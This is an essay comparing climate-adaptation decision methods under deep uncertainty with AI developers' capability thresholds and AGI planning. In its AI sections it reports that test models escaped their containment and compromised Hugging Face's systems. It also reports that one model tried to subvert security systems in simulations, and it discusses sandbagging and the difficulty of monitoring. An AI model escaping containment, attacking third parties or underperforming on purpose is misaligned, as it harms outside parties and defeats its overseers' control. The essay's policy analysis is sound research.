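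Cooke objects that words are a poor substitute for numbers. He takes six statements from an American report on climate science, each of which the report makes with at least 80% confidence. The chance that all six are true could be anything from 0 to 80%, depending on how they are related, which the report's wording doesn't make clear. He also thinks researchers have misread Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that one could call risk and uncertainty "objective" and "subjective" probability. In Cooke's view, people often use deep uncertainty as an excuse for not quantifying.

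Cooke's targets include the definition of deep uncertainty in *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* (Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai, 2005), which refers to the many scientific and social factors that make it hard to define and quantify. Cooke replies that dealing with such factors is routine work for an uncertainty analyst. He would measure experts' performance and use the results to combine their probabilities. This is better than trusting reputations, but experts who do well on questions that scientists can already check may not do as well on the climate of the 2080s.

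Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues worried that officials tend to believe the probabilities that fit their own values and to treat a summary of opinion as a fact about the world. Lopez (2011) adds that when equally reasonable methods produce very different probability distributions, no single distribution is a robust basis for a decision, and overconfidence in one can lead to the wrong adaptation.

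The two sides are partly arguing about different quantities. Scientists can estimate climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, by comparing simulations with temperatures recorded since 1856. Lempert and colleagues value these estimates but find similar methods less convincing for population, technology and politics, where the coming century may not resemble the last one.

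Dessai and Hulme changed their emphasis as the debate went on. In *Climatic implications of revised IPCC emissions scenarios*, they ran thousands of simulations with a probability distribution for each main variable, and cited the view that anything less than a fully probabilistic treatment was inadequate. By 2004 they thought it was still an open question whether adaptation policy needs probabilities, because the answer depends on the context. They saw room for methods that combine scenarios with conditional probabilities, such as the chance of drier summers if emissions follow a given path.

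This compromise suits adaptation better than the original dispute suggests, because the choice of emission scenario matters mainly later in the century. A water utility planning for the 2040s can largely ignore that choice. It still faces uncertainty about how the climate will physically respond, which is much greater for local rainfall than for temperature. Planners of a dam or barrier that must last until 2100 have to deal with uncertainty about both emissions and the climate's response.

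Smith and Stern (2011) argue that governments can still act rationally when scientists cannot supply probabilities, since scientists may be certain that an impact would be huge without being able to measure it. *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?* proposes decision rules that keep probabilities of different quality separate, on the grounds that a single summary distribution hides the difference between probabilities based on data and those based on judgement.

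### Framing a decision and making one

Philosophers who study decisions usually begin with a table whose rows are the available actions and whose columns are the possible states of the world. Each cell holds the outcome of one action in one state. The table of the town's costs under four kinds of river flow is a small example. Under expected-utility theory, the person deciding gives every state a probability and every outcome a value, then chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average value.

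Helgeson observes that most of this theory starts when the table is complete, and that methods for deep uncertainty are mainly ways to fill it in. A stress test determines where to draw the lines between columns. Scenario discovery also determines which of many factors the columns should include. Adaptive planning adds rows. Helgeson's example is a plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, in which Jan Kwakkel and colleagues (2010) started with a proposal to expand capacity. They turned it into an option that wasn't on the original list by adding noise insulation for residents, a wider mix of airlines in case the main carrier moved to Paris, and higher landing fees for dirtier aircraft if emissions rose by more than 10%.

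On this account the methods and the theory are mostly complementary. A utility can use a stress test to define its states, then give them probabilities and choose by expected loss, which is close to what decision-scaling does. They conflict at the last step if the utility ranks its options by a robustness measure instead of expected loss. Adding an expensive pipeline to the town's list of options moved storage ahead of recycling on the regret measure. If someone has fixed probabilities and maximises expected utility, adding an option she rejects can never reverse her ranking of the other two.

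Expected-utility theory and bottom-up methods also differ somewhat on how to build the table. Leonard Savage, who gave expected-utility theory its standard form, wanted each outcome to be specific enough that nothing relevant to its value was left open. Bottom-up methods accept columns in which a strategy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because this keeps the columns simple. Groves and Lempert (2007), for example, compared 24 strategies for water supply in southern California and reduced 16 uncertain factors to two boxes and a remainder. In the box called "Rapid Growth", the main strategy still succeeded in 39% of the simulations.

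Those boxes also describe only where the strategy that looked best under the state's official demand projections fails. An analyst who used them as the columns of a table comparing two other strategies would be using columns designed for a third. She can redraw the boxes around each serious option, and advocates consider the different views useful. But she then has several tables and no rule for combining them, whereas theorists generally expect deliberation to end with a single table.

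Helgeson suggests that as uncertainty deepens, more of the difficulty lies in setting up the decision. If so, a method that leads people to a better option may help them more than a better rule for choosing among poor ones. He quotes the psychologist Jonathan Baron: "I cannot choose it if I do not think of it". Experiments are needed to find out whether the methods do lead people to better options.

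### Scenarios and forecasts in an experiment

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future. All participants used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many varied options, but one group saw the uncertainty as scenarios and the other as forecasts. According to Columbia University's description of the project, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the researchers were testing whether scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional, adaptive options.

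The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the group that saw scenarios picked robust strategies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to that group's greater attention to the worst futures.

The result supports the claim that presentation changes choices, but it is weaker evidence that scenarios lead people to look for different options. The tool may partly explain this, since it encouraged both groups to explore widely. It also isn't clear that the scenario group chose better. Columbia University describes a plan to measure how often people found the successful adaptive strategy, or made the "right" decision. If "right" means robust, people are scored by the standard that scenario methods recommend. Someone who trusted the forecast and accepted a small chance of a bad outcome might do better on average if the forecast was accurate, and worse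 if it wasn't.

The experiment also used a hypothetical fishery, and its participants had nothing at stake. Other experiments are scarce. Phadnis et al. (2017) searched for studies of how scenario planning affects managers' judgement and found only three, all with students as subjects. Two examined people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, participants who used scenarios were less influenced by how a problem was worded and rated their own decisions more highly. A field study linked scenario planning with faster company growth, but prosperous companies may have more time to plan. Most of this work concerned scenarios for business strategy, not computer searches for the causes of failure. Parker and colleagues tested scenario discovery more directly, through experiments and interviews with decision-makers, but such methods can show only how people respond to an analysis.

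### Several methods on one problem

Another way to test the methods is to apply them to the same problem. Hall and colleagues (2012) analyzed greenhouse gas policy with both info-gap and RDM and got slightly different recommendations. They traced the differences to the order of the steps, the treatment of gains and losses, and how each method handles vague information about probability.

Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) compared RDM with adaptation pathways on an invented river modelled on part of the Rhine delta. They found the two complementary, because RDM showed more clearly when problems would occur and what the trade-offs were, while pathways offered a natural way to respond over time. They also found that RDM gives no direct guidance on many of the choices an analyst has to make, so two competent teams could reach different plans. Also in 2016, Tom Roach and colleagues compared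 info-gap theory with robust optimisation, a computer search for options that perform well across many futures, on a water system resembling one in Sussex. Robust optimisation produced cheaper plans at every target level of robustness, but the two methods defined robustness differently, so the lower cost doesn't prove that its plans were better.

Changing the robustness measure within one method can have as much effect as changing the method. McPhail and colleagues cite a study of Europe's energy system by Kwakkel and colleagues, which concluded that no single measure was clearly superior. The software from McPhail's group repeats the ranking of options under different measures and sets of scenarios. The group acknowledges that if the ranking keeps changing, decision-makers may be unable to say which option is most robust.

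When several methods lead to the same option, this is weaker confirmation than it appears, because analysts usually run them all on the same system model. In principle, researchers could go further with a simulation. They could draw a "true" future at random, use each method to choose a plan without knowing that future, and add up the costs over thousands of trials. But they would have to decide how often each kind of future should come up. Under deep uncertainty, people don't agree on those frequencies, and which method performed best would depend on them.

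### Use in practice

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report found that a large proportion of assessments still took the standard approach of starting from climate scenarios, although other approaches were becoming more common. In a 2016 review of RDM for adaptation, Ajay Bhave and colleagues noted few applications in developing countries. One barrier is that many agencies lack the time and money to run a detailed model thousands of times. The larger American water agencies that have adopted these methods are therefore not typical users.

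None of this work shows that planners who started from thresholds achieved better outcomes than planners who started from forecasts. The studies show that the methods can change an analysis, that people may choose differently after seeing the results, and that some users value the methods. For the Inland Empire, the researchers counted how many simulated futures a revised plan would survive, so they showed an improvement only in their model.

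Better evidence would be hard to collect. Many of the plans are meant to work until 2070 or later, and each place will experience only one of its possible climates, so a plan's success will depend partly on luck. A careless plan could succeed because the century was wet, for example. Agencies that choose demanding methods may also have better staff and more money, which would help them whatever method they used.

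Researchers could still make some progress by replaying old decisions. For a reservoir that a city planned in 1975, for example, they could give one team a forecast and another a threshold-first method, and limit both to the data available at the time. They could then compare the teams' choices with the river's actual flow. A few dozen such cases in different climates would be informative, though a single one would prove little, provided the teams didn't know the result. Decisions made every year, such as when to restrict water use, would produce evidence faster.

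In his 2025 paper, Lempert defends the methods more for how they could change the way experts and the public deal with each other than for such outcomes. He argues that experts and decision-makers are certain to be surprised, so analysts should use several models, plan to learn, and work out robust solutions with the people affected. He believes this could repair relations between policy experts, officials and the public. Researchers could test that claim within a few years by measuring trust before and after a planning process. The evidence so far is mixed. Participants in the Inland Empire workshops found the RDM results more usable than traditional scenarios but much harder to explain.

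## Capability thresholds in AI safety policies

AI companies also have to prepare for conditions they can't forecast. They don't know exactly what their next model (the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot) will be able to do, and experts disagree about how dangerous its abilities would be. Several companies have therefore written policies around capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards or other action are needed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists nine companies with such thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

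### Building a threshold

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes step by step how OpenAI constructs its thresholds. OpenAI starts with a threat model, a story of how AI could lead to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also looks for a plausible causal path, a way to measure the relevant ability, an outcome that was impossible with the tools of 2021, and harm that is immediate or irreversible. It decided that three subjects met these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

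The next step is to name the ability that the story depends on. In one story, terrorists with only basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI therefore set a threshold called High at the point where a model gives such people meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Its upper threshold, Critical, is based on a different story, in which a model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

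Testers can't ask novices to make a weapon, so they measure proxies. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Most tests run automatically, and OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If a model scores high, OpenAI can follow up with slower evaluations, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals.

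The last step is to attach a safeguard to the threshold. A model at the High level needs protection against misuse before release, and OpenAI must secure it against theft during development. At the Critical level, safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified standards good enough for that level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

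### If-then commitments

These rules generally take the form "if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in ...", with a delay if necessary. Holden Karnofsky (2024) used that wording for the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, and called such rules if-then commitments. The idea was older, and Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, credits METR, the researcher Paul Christiano and the British government as well as Karnofsky.

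Supporters hoped that if-then commitments would avoid a stalemate over forecasts. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), people can adopt such commitments without agreeing on whether major AI risks are imminent, as long as they agree that certain situations would call for certain precautions. Lempert and colleagues make nearly the same case for robust decision making.

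Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. In the most extreme cases, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the threshold. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries at the summit also agreed to work on shared thresholds. By March 2025, METR (2025) was able to compare twelve companies' policies.

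Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The policies differ in their starting points. Meta's 2025 framework started with catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the capabilities that would make them possible. OpenAI acknowledged this framework as an influence on its own criteria.

Some of this is now required by law. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document covers smaller disasters, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

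### Astra and the Critical level

Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model to reach one of OpenAI's Critical thresholds. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

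On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI immediately tightened security by restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, monitoring the model's written reasoning for risky behaviour, and pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

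Also that summer, other OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post published on 18 August, describes the response to both events. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored.

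On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, and on 1 September it declared Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but the company worried that it had seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, a widely used program for running web code. On the new test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

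Two days later, OpenAI released the model. It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. It also warned that the new checks might stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lagged behind its Astra model. In April 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Three weeks after its first warning about Astra, it applied the 2025 definition of Critical to the model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. By 28 September the company wanted structured safety documentation before any further frontier reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for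 frontier AI training* describes the framework for this documentation as unfinished. OpenAI's *Safety*, the index of its safety posts, lists no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November.

Whether OpenAI kept its rule to halt is therefore debatable. The company stopped some work and restarted the large run only after putting new requirements in place. But it wrote those requirements and judged them sufficient itself, and it resumed training without first publishing a revised standard for the Critical level.

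### "Crossed" and "cannot rule out"

The announcements of 7 August and 1 September made different claims. "Cannot rule out" means that the tests did not settle whether the model has the ability, while "crossed" means that the developer has enough evidence to say it does.

The gap exists because a proxy test is better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. Someone who can't pass a basic chemistry exam is unlikely to make a chemical weapon, but millions of people who pass couldn't make one either. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has.

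An invented example puts numbers on this. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous ability, that nine in ten of the dangerous models pass a test, and that three in ten of the harmless ones pass too. The chance that a model is dangerous is then:

After a pass: 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

After a fail: 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) = about 1.6%

A developer who waits for proof of danger will do nothing after a model passes. But if strict safeguards cost a twentieth of the loss they would prevent, they are worth adopting once the probability of that loss exceeds 5%. In the example, one in four models that pass is dangerous, so the developer should already have acted. OpenAI's practice of treating a model as over the threshold when it can't rule that out fits this reasoning. The drawback is that the other three in four would carry safeguards they don't need.

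A failed test is less reassuring than the 1.6% figure suggests, because the calculation relies on knowing how often a dangerous model fails. OpenAI calls any single round of testing a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since users may later find better tools or prompts. A model might also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test. OpenAI lists this behaviour, called sandbagging, as a research problem, and its fallback is to assume a cautious upper limit on the true score.

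Deciding that a threshold has been crossed also takes judgement. The Critical definition refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, while the evidence OpenAI described covered a browser, an operating system and a set of flaws in V8. It is reasonable to infer from these that the skill extends to many systems, but other experts could have declared the threshold crossed earlier or later.

Anthropic's chemical and biological levels raise a similar difficulty. CB-1, the lower level, covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In its June 2026 safety report for two new models, *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true, because even significant help may not enable a capable group to produce a novel weapon. The judgment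 depends on how much help the definition of CB-2 requires, and for what purpose. As with the coping zones on the Great Lakes, the label "not crossed" gives little idea of how close the model came to the threshold.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. That version matched levels of capability with required protections, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

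The company gave up that promise in February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) consists largely of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety work, and regular Risk Reports with outside review. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company has kept revising the policy, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

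Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite drew on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. One shortcoming, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*, was growing uncertainty about when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The other main consideration was competition, because a careful developer that stops alone may leave the lead to a less careful one.

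The first reason, uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold, isn't enough on its own to make a developer drop the pledge. A developer that can't tell can treat the threshold as crossed, as OpenAI did with Astra. But this makes pauses more frequent, and each pause hurts the developer more when rivals keep going, so the uncertainty matters mainly because of the competition.

OpenAI has a clause for the same problem. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it confirms the facts, publicly announces the change, adds no meaningful risk overall and stays more protective than the rival. The Anthropic provision, as Semafor describes it, concerns whether to pause at all.

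Critics see a commitment that disappears when it becomes hard to keep. The newsletter that had traced the origins of if-then commitments titled its report on the rewrite *The end of voluntary pauses*. An earlier post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, made a broader complaint. It described the lines a cautious person would have drawn in 2020, such as a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims, and said that models had since crossed or nearly crossed all of them without any pause. The comparison is a little unfair, because lines drawn with less knowledge may be badly placed, but it identifies a real risk for any policy whose writers can move the lines as they approach them.

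OpenAI's framework also drew this criticism before Astra tested it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* preferred the 2025 version's structure to the previous version's, but noted that the new document didn't say how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

Later events give only modest support to either side. OpenAI, which had a written rule to halt, paused some work and resumed it within weeks. Anthropic no longer had its former pledge but still delayed the first stage of training new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

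### Comparison with adaptation thresholds

Capability thresholds have the same basic purpose as the thresholds in a water or flood plan, which is to tie an action to a condition instead of a date. They differ in four respects, with OpenAI's as the best-documented example:

| | Adaptation thresholds | AI capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Variable measured | Usually the performance of the system that people want to protect | Mostly what a model can do in tests |
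| Who sets the line | Stakeholders, specialists or governments | The developer |
| Link from variable to harm | A model of the system, run under many conditions | A described causal path, expert judgement and some risk estimates |
| Lead time | Calculated, in plans that use triggers | Recognised, but without a published figure |

On the Great Lakes, working groups for the six interests, including shoreline owners, chose the indicators. OpenAI takes advice from outside experts and government bodies, but its own staff propose the thresholds and its leaders decide whether a model has reached one. The people whom an attack on a hospital or power grid would harm have no comparable group.

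Outside scrutiny has grown since the Hugging Face break-in. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the access OpenAI has promised METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to study its models, training and monitoring. These groups can check whether the evidence is sound, but the agreement, as described, doesn't give them a say in setting the thresholds.

The link between thresholds and harm is weaker than in the climate studies. Brown and colleagues could calculate how Boston's reservoirs would perform at any combination of temperature and precipitation. OpenAI's documents describe how an ability could lead to a disaster, and the company says it estimates the probability and severity of the harm for several kinds of risk. But the published thresholds don't come with a response function that shows how expected harm rises with ability. So nobody outside the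 company can check, as the town's engineers did, how the decision changes if a threshold moves by a tenth.

OpenAI makes some allowance for lead time. It starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision, and it also applies its rules for Critical models to models it forecasts will reach that level. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a problem, and it expects staff to stop the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

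The framework has no such timetable for building the safeguards themselves. The lead-time rule subtracts the growth expected during construction from the threshold, so it needs a measurable scale and a growth rate, and the threshold "many well-protected systems" provides neither. Test scores are a poor substitute because a test can't measure further progress once a model scores 100%. OpenAI had known since April 2025 that it would need a standard for Critical models, but it defined and began to apply stronger security rules only in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, when the model that needed them already existed.

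### Stressor or performance

In stress-test terms, a model's ability is a stressor. It puts pressure on hospitals, software and power grids as warming does on a reservoir, and the harm depends on how well they withstand it. With 2 °C of warming, the town's river could have a flow of 1.00 or 0.80, depending on rainfall, so a 2 °C threshold would be a poor guide to whether the town has water.

The same applies to cyberattacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers using a certain model discover ten new flaws a month in a hospital's software. If repairs take half a month on average, about five flaws are open at any time. If defenders use similar tools and repair each flaw in three days, about one is open, even though the attackers are just as capable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* relies on this difference when it urges governments to get advanced AI to defenders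 during a "defender's window", before attackers have the same tools.

The Hugging Face break-in supports the same conclusion. Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, was not involved, so the models that did the damage were below that level. They harmed a third party because the controls around them failed. A threshold on the performance of those controls, such as the share of tests in which a model tries to leave its authorised environment, would have addressed the problem more directly. OpenAI later measured something similar in simulated tests without production safeguards, where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

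OpenAI defines most of its thresholds by the stressor, but there are several exceptions. The Critical threshold for AI research has two versions. The first is an ability, a research agent better than any human scientist. The second is an outcome, a generation of progress (such as from OpenAI's o1 model to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The cybersecurity thresholds are mixed because they refer to well-protected real systems. If the world's software became much harder to break, a model could fall below a threshold without losing any skill.

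OpenAI is also supposed to choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and set a minimum level of performance. One measurement of this kind is the share of disallowed requests a model refused in a set of cyber tests, which was 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Seoul commitments go further because they concern the risk that remains after safeguards.

Developers have a good reason not to rely on outcomes alone. OpenAI restricts its framework to harms that are immediate or irreversible, so a rule that applied only after thousands of deaths would come too late. Even its outcome-based threshold for AI research takes months to confirm, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. Sea wall planners likewise act on the height of the sea before any street floods. In this respect, a capability threshold is closer to a trigger than to a failure threshold. However, planners can calculate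 how far the sea has to rise before the wall fails, and AI developers have no comparable calculation.

A proposal that OpenAI made on 30 November 2026 would place a threshold even further from the harm. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, based on a measure called perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure is better:

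perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the pieces that actually came next)

If a model gave the correct next pieces of text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Perplexity is continuous, so developers could track their distance from a limit and estimate when they would reach it, which the verbal thresholds don't allow. But it doesn't directly measure capabilities related to weapons or cyberattacks. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

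The condition for passing the first limit is closer to a performance threshold. OpenAI suggests that developers should have to show they can still reliably monitor what a model is doing, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

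## Could AI strategy start from thresholds of failure?

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when their own models need stronger safeguards, but hospitals, power companies and governments have to prepare for models that other people build. Much of the advice they get starts with a forecast, as the water utility's did.

### Forecasting the arrival of AI

AI forecasts often follow a chain of estimates like the one that leads from emissions to river flow. A forecaster projects how much computing power developers will buy, estimates what a model trained with it could do, and then estimates the effect on jobs, security or economic growth. Forecasters usually try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of such forecasts, defines AGI as systems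 that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. In the latest large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The median had been 2060 in a survey one year before. Prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. The wording of the question matters as much as the forecasting method. When researchers in the latest survey were asked about the full automation of labour, their median date was 2116.

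Some of the models compare computers with the human brain, and estimates of the brain's computing capacity span orders of magnitude. Nobody can yet check the accuracy of AGI forecasts, because AGI hasn't arrived. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'.

Sarma and colleagues had language models draft most of their report, then checked and revised it. This is a reason to treat its judgements with some care, though its figures come from published surveys.

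### Proposals that start from the plan

A planner could start with a decision, such as whether to build a new defence, and find the level of AI ability at which the present arrangements would fail. She would then need to ask only whether models could reach that level before a remedy is ready.

Several proposals from 2026 partly take this approach. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what everyone should do if prevention fails. The paper proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.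 Companies with good plans might get access to public computing power, and those that failed to act on their own triggers might forfeit a bond.

Mengesha appeals to RDM because people who disagree about the odds of a disaster can still disclose how they would respond to one. Mengesha also relies on experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avert a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold lay. That supports sharing plans, but it also suggests that cooperation could fail under an AI strategy built on thresholds nobody has located.

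*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments could build on the capability lists they already keep. A capability here is something a government can do in an emergency, not something a model can do. The US disaster agency, FEMA, already uses disaster scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needs. Doing the same for AI would produce a list far beyond any budget, so officials would use a method such as RDM to choose, favouring capabilities that help in many futures or protect cheaply against the worst ones. They would revisit the choice when conditions passed agreed signposts.

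Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on the date of AGI:

| Policy | Dependence on timing | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in testing AI, tracking of trends, international forums | Useful whether advanced AI comes in 2030 or 2050 | Now |
| Strict near-term safety requirements | Makes sense if timelines are short | After stating that assumption, with regular review |
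| Waiting to see how jobs change | Makes sense if timelines are long | After stating that assumption, with regular review |
| Security measures | Depends on what models can do | When a model demonstrates a dangerous ability |

Sarma and colleagues also suggest triggers, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own, but these would start a reassessment rather than a set action. They distrust automatic "trip wires" because AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown difficult tests without any dramatic change in policy. An adaptation planner could reply that those milestones were never triggers as planners use the term, because nobody had prepared an action for them.

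Two other RAND papers recommend resilience regardless of when advanced AI arrives. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes four hypothetical futures in which AI brings large benefits but accidents and misuse offset them to different degrees. Jackson argues that a country that absorbs AI accidents well could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States put avoiding disaster ahead of winning a race to AGI, without restricting the pace of progress. Both strategies aim at robustness, but Jackson's four handwritten futures are too few to show where a resilience plan would itself fail.

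### The missing study

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an RDM or decision-scaling study of an AI decision. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study. It looked for combinations of policies against three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation alone, which gives more than two billion possible combinations.

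For each combination the computer tried, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. Another model, adjusted to match ratings by members of the public, scored how severe and widespread the harm in each story seemed. Barnett and colleagues rated the cost of each measure themselves. An evolutionary search then looked for combinations with a high value of

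score = α × (reduction in perceived harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

When the three weights were equal, the search chose a few cheap and popular measures. When harm reduction counted most, it chose many.

This resembles the search stage of many-objective RDM, but Barnett and colleagues vary the policies and the weights, not future conditions, and they do not look for conditions in which a good combination stops working. They also state that their score measures how harmful a story seems to readers, not how much harm a policy would prevent.

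An RDM study would need a simulation in which companies, governments and attackers respond to each other. Analysts would run each policy through thousands of futures with different rates of progress and different behaviour by rivals. So far, advocates have only proposed building such a model, as open software that policy institutes could adapt.

### A defence that takes 18 months

Even without a simulation, the lead-time rule can show what starting from a failure level would involve. The best-known measure of AI ability it could be applied to is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

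Analysts have published several doubling times. Sarma and colleagues cite seven months for the period since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. METR's January 2026 revision gave 89 days for progress since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that revision, estimates tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 110 days, with a slowdown likely in 2026 or 2027.

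Suppose that a group of hospitals needs 18 months to install a new defence. Suppose also that their present defences fail once a model has a horizon of 160 hours, about four weeks of a skilled person's work. Both figures are invented, and the time horizon stands in for the danger only as an illustration. The trigger is 160 hours divided by the growth expected during the lead time:

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Trigger, 18-month lead time | Trigger, 6-month lead time |
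|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 71 times | 2.2 hours | 39 hours |
| 4 months | 23 times | 7 hours | 57 hours |
| 7 months | 6 times | 27 hours | 88 hours |

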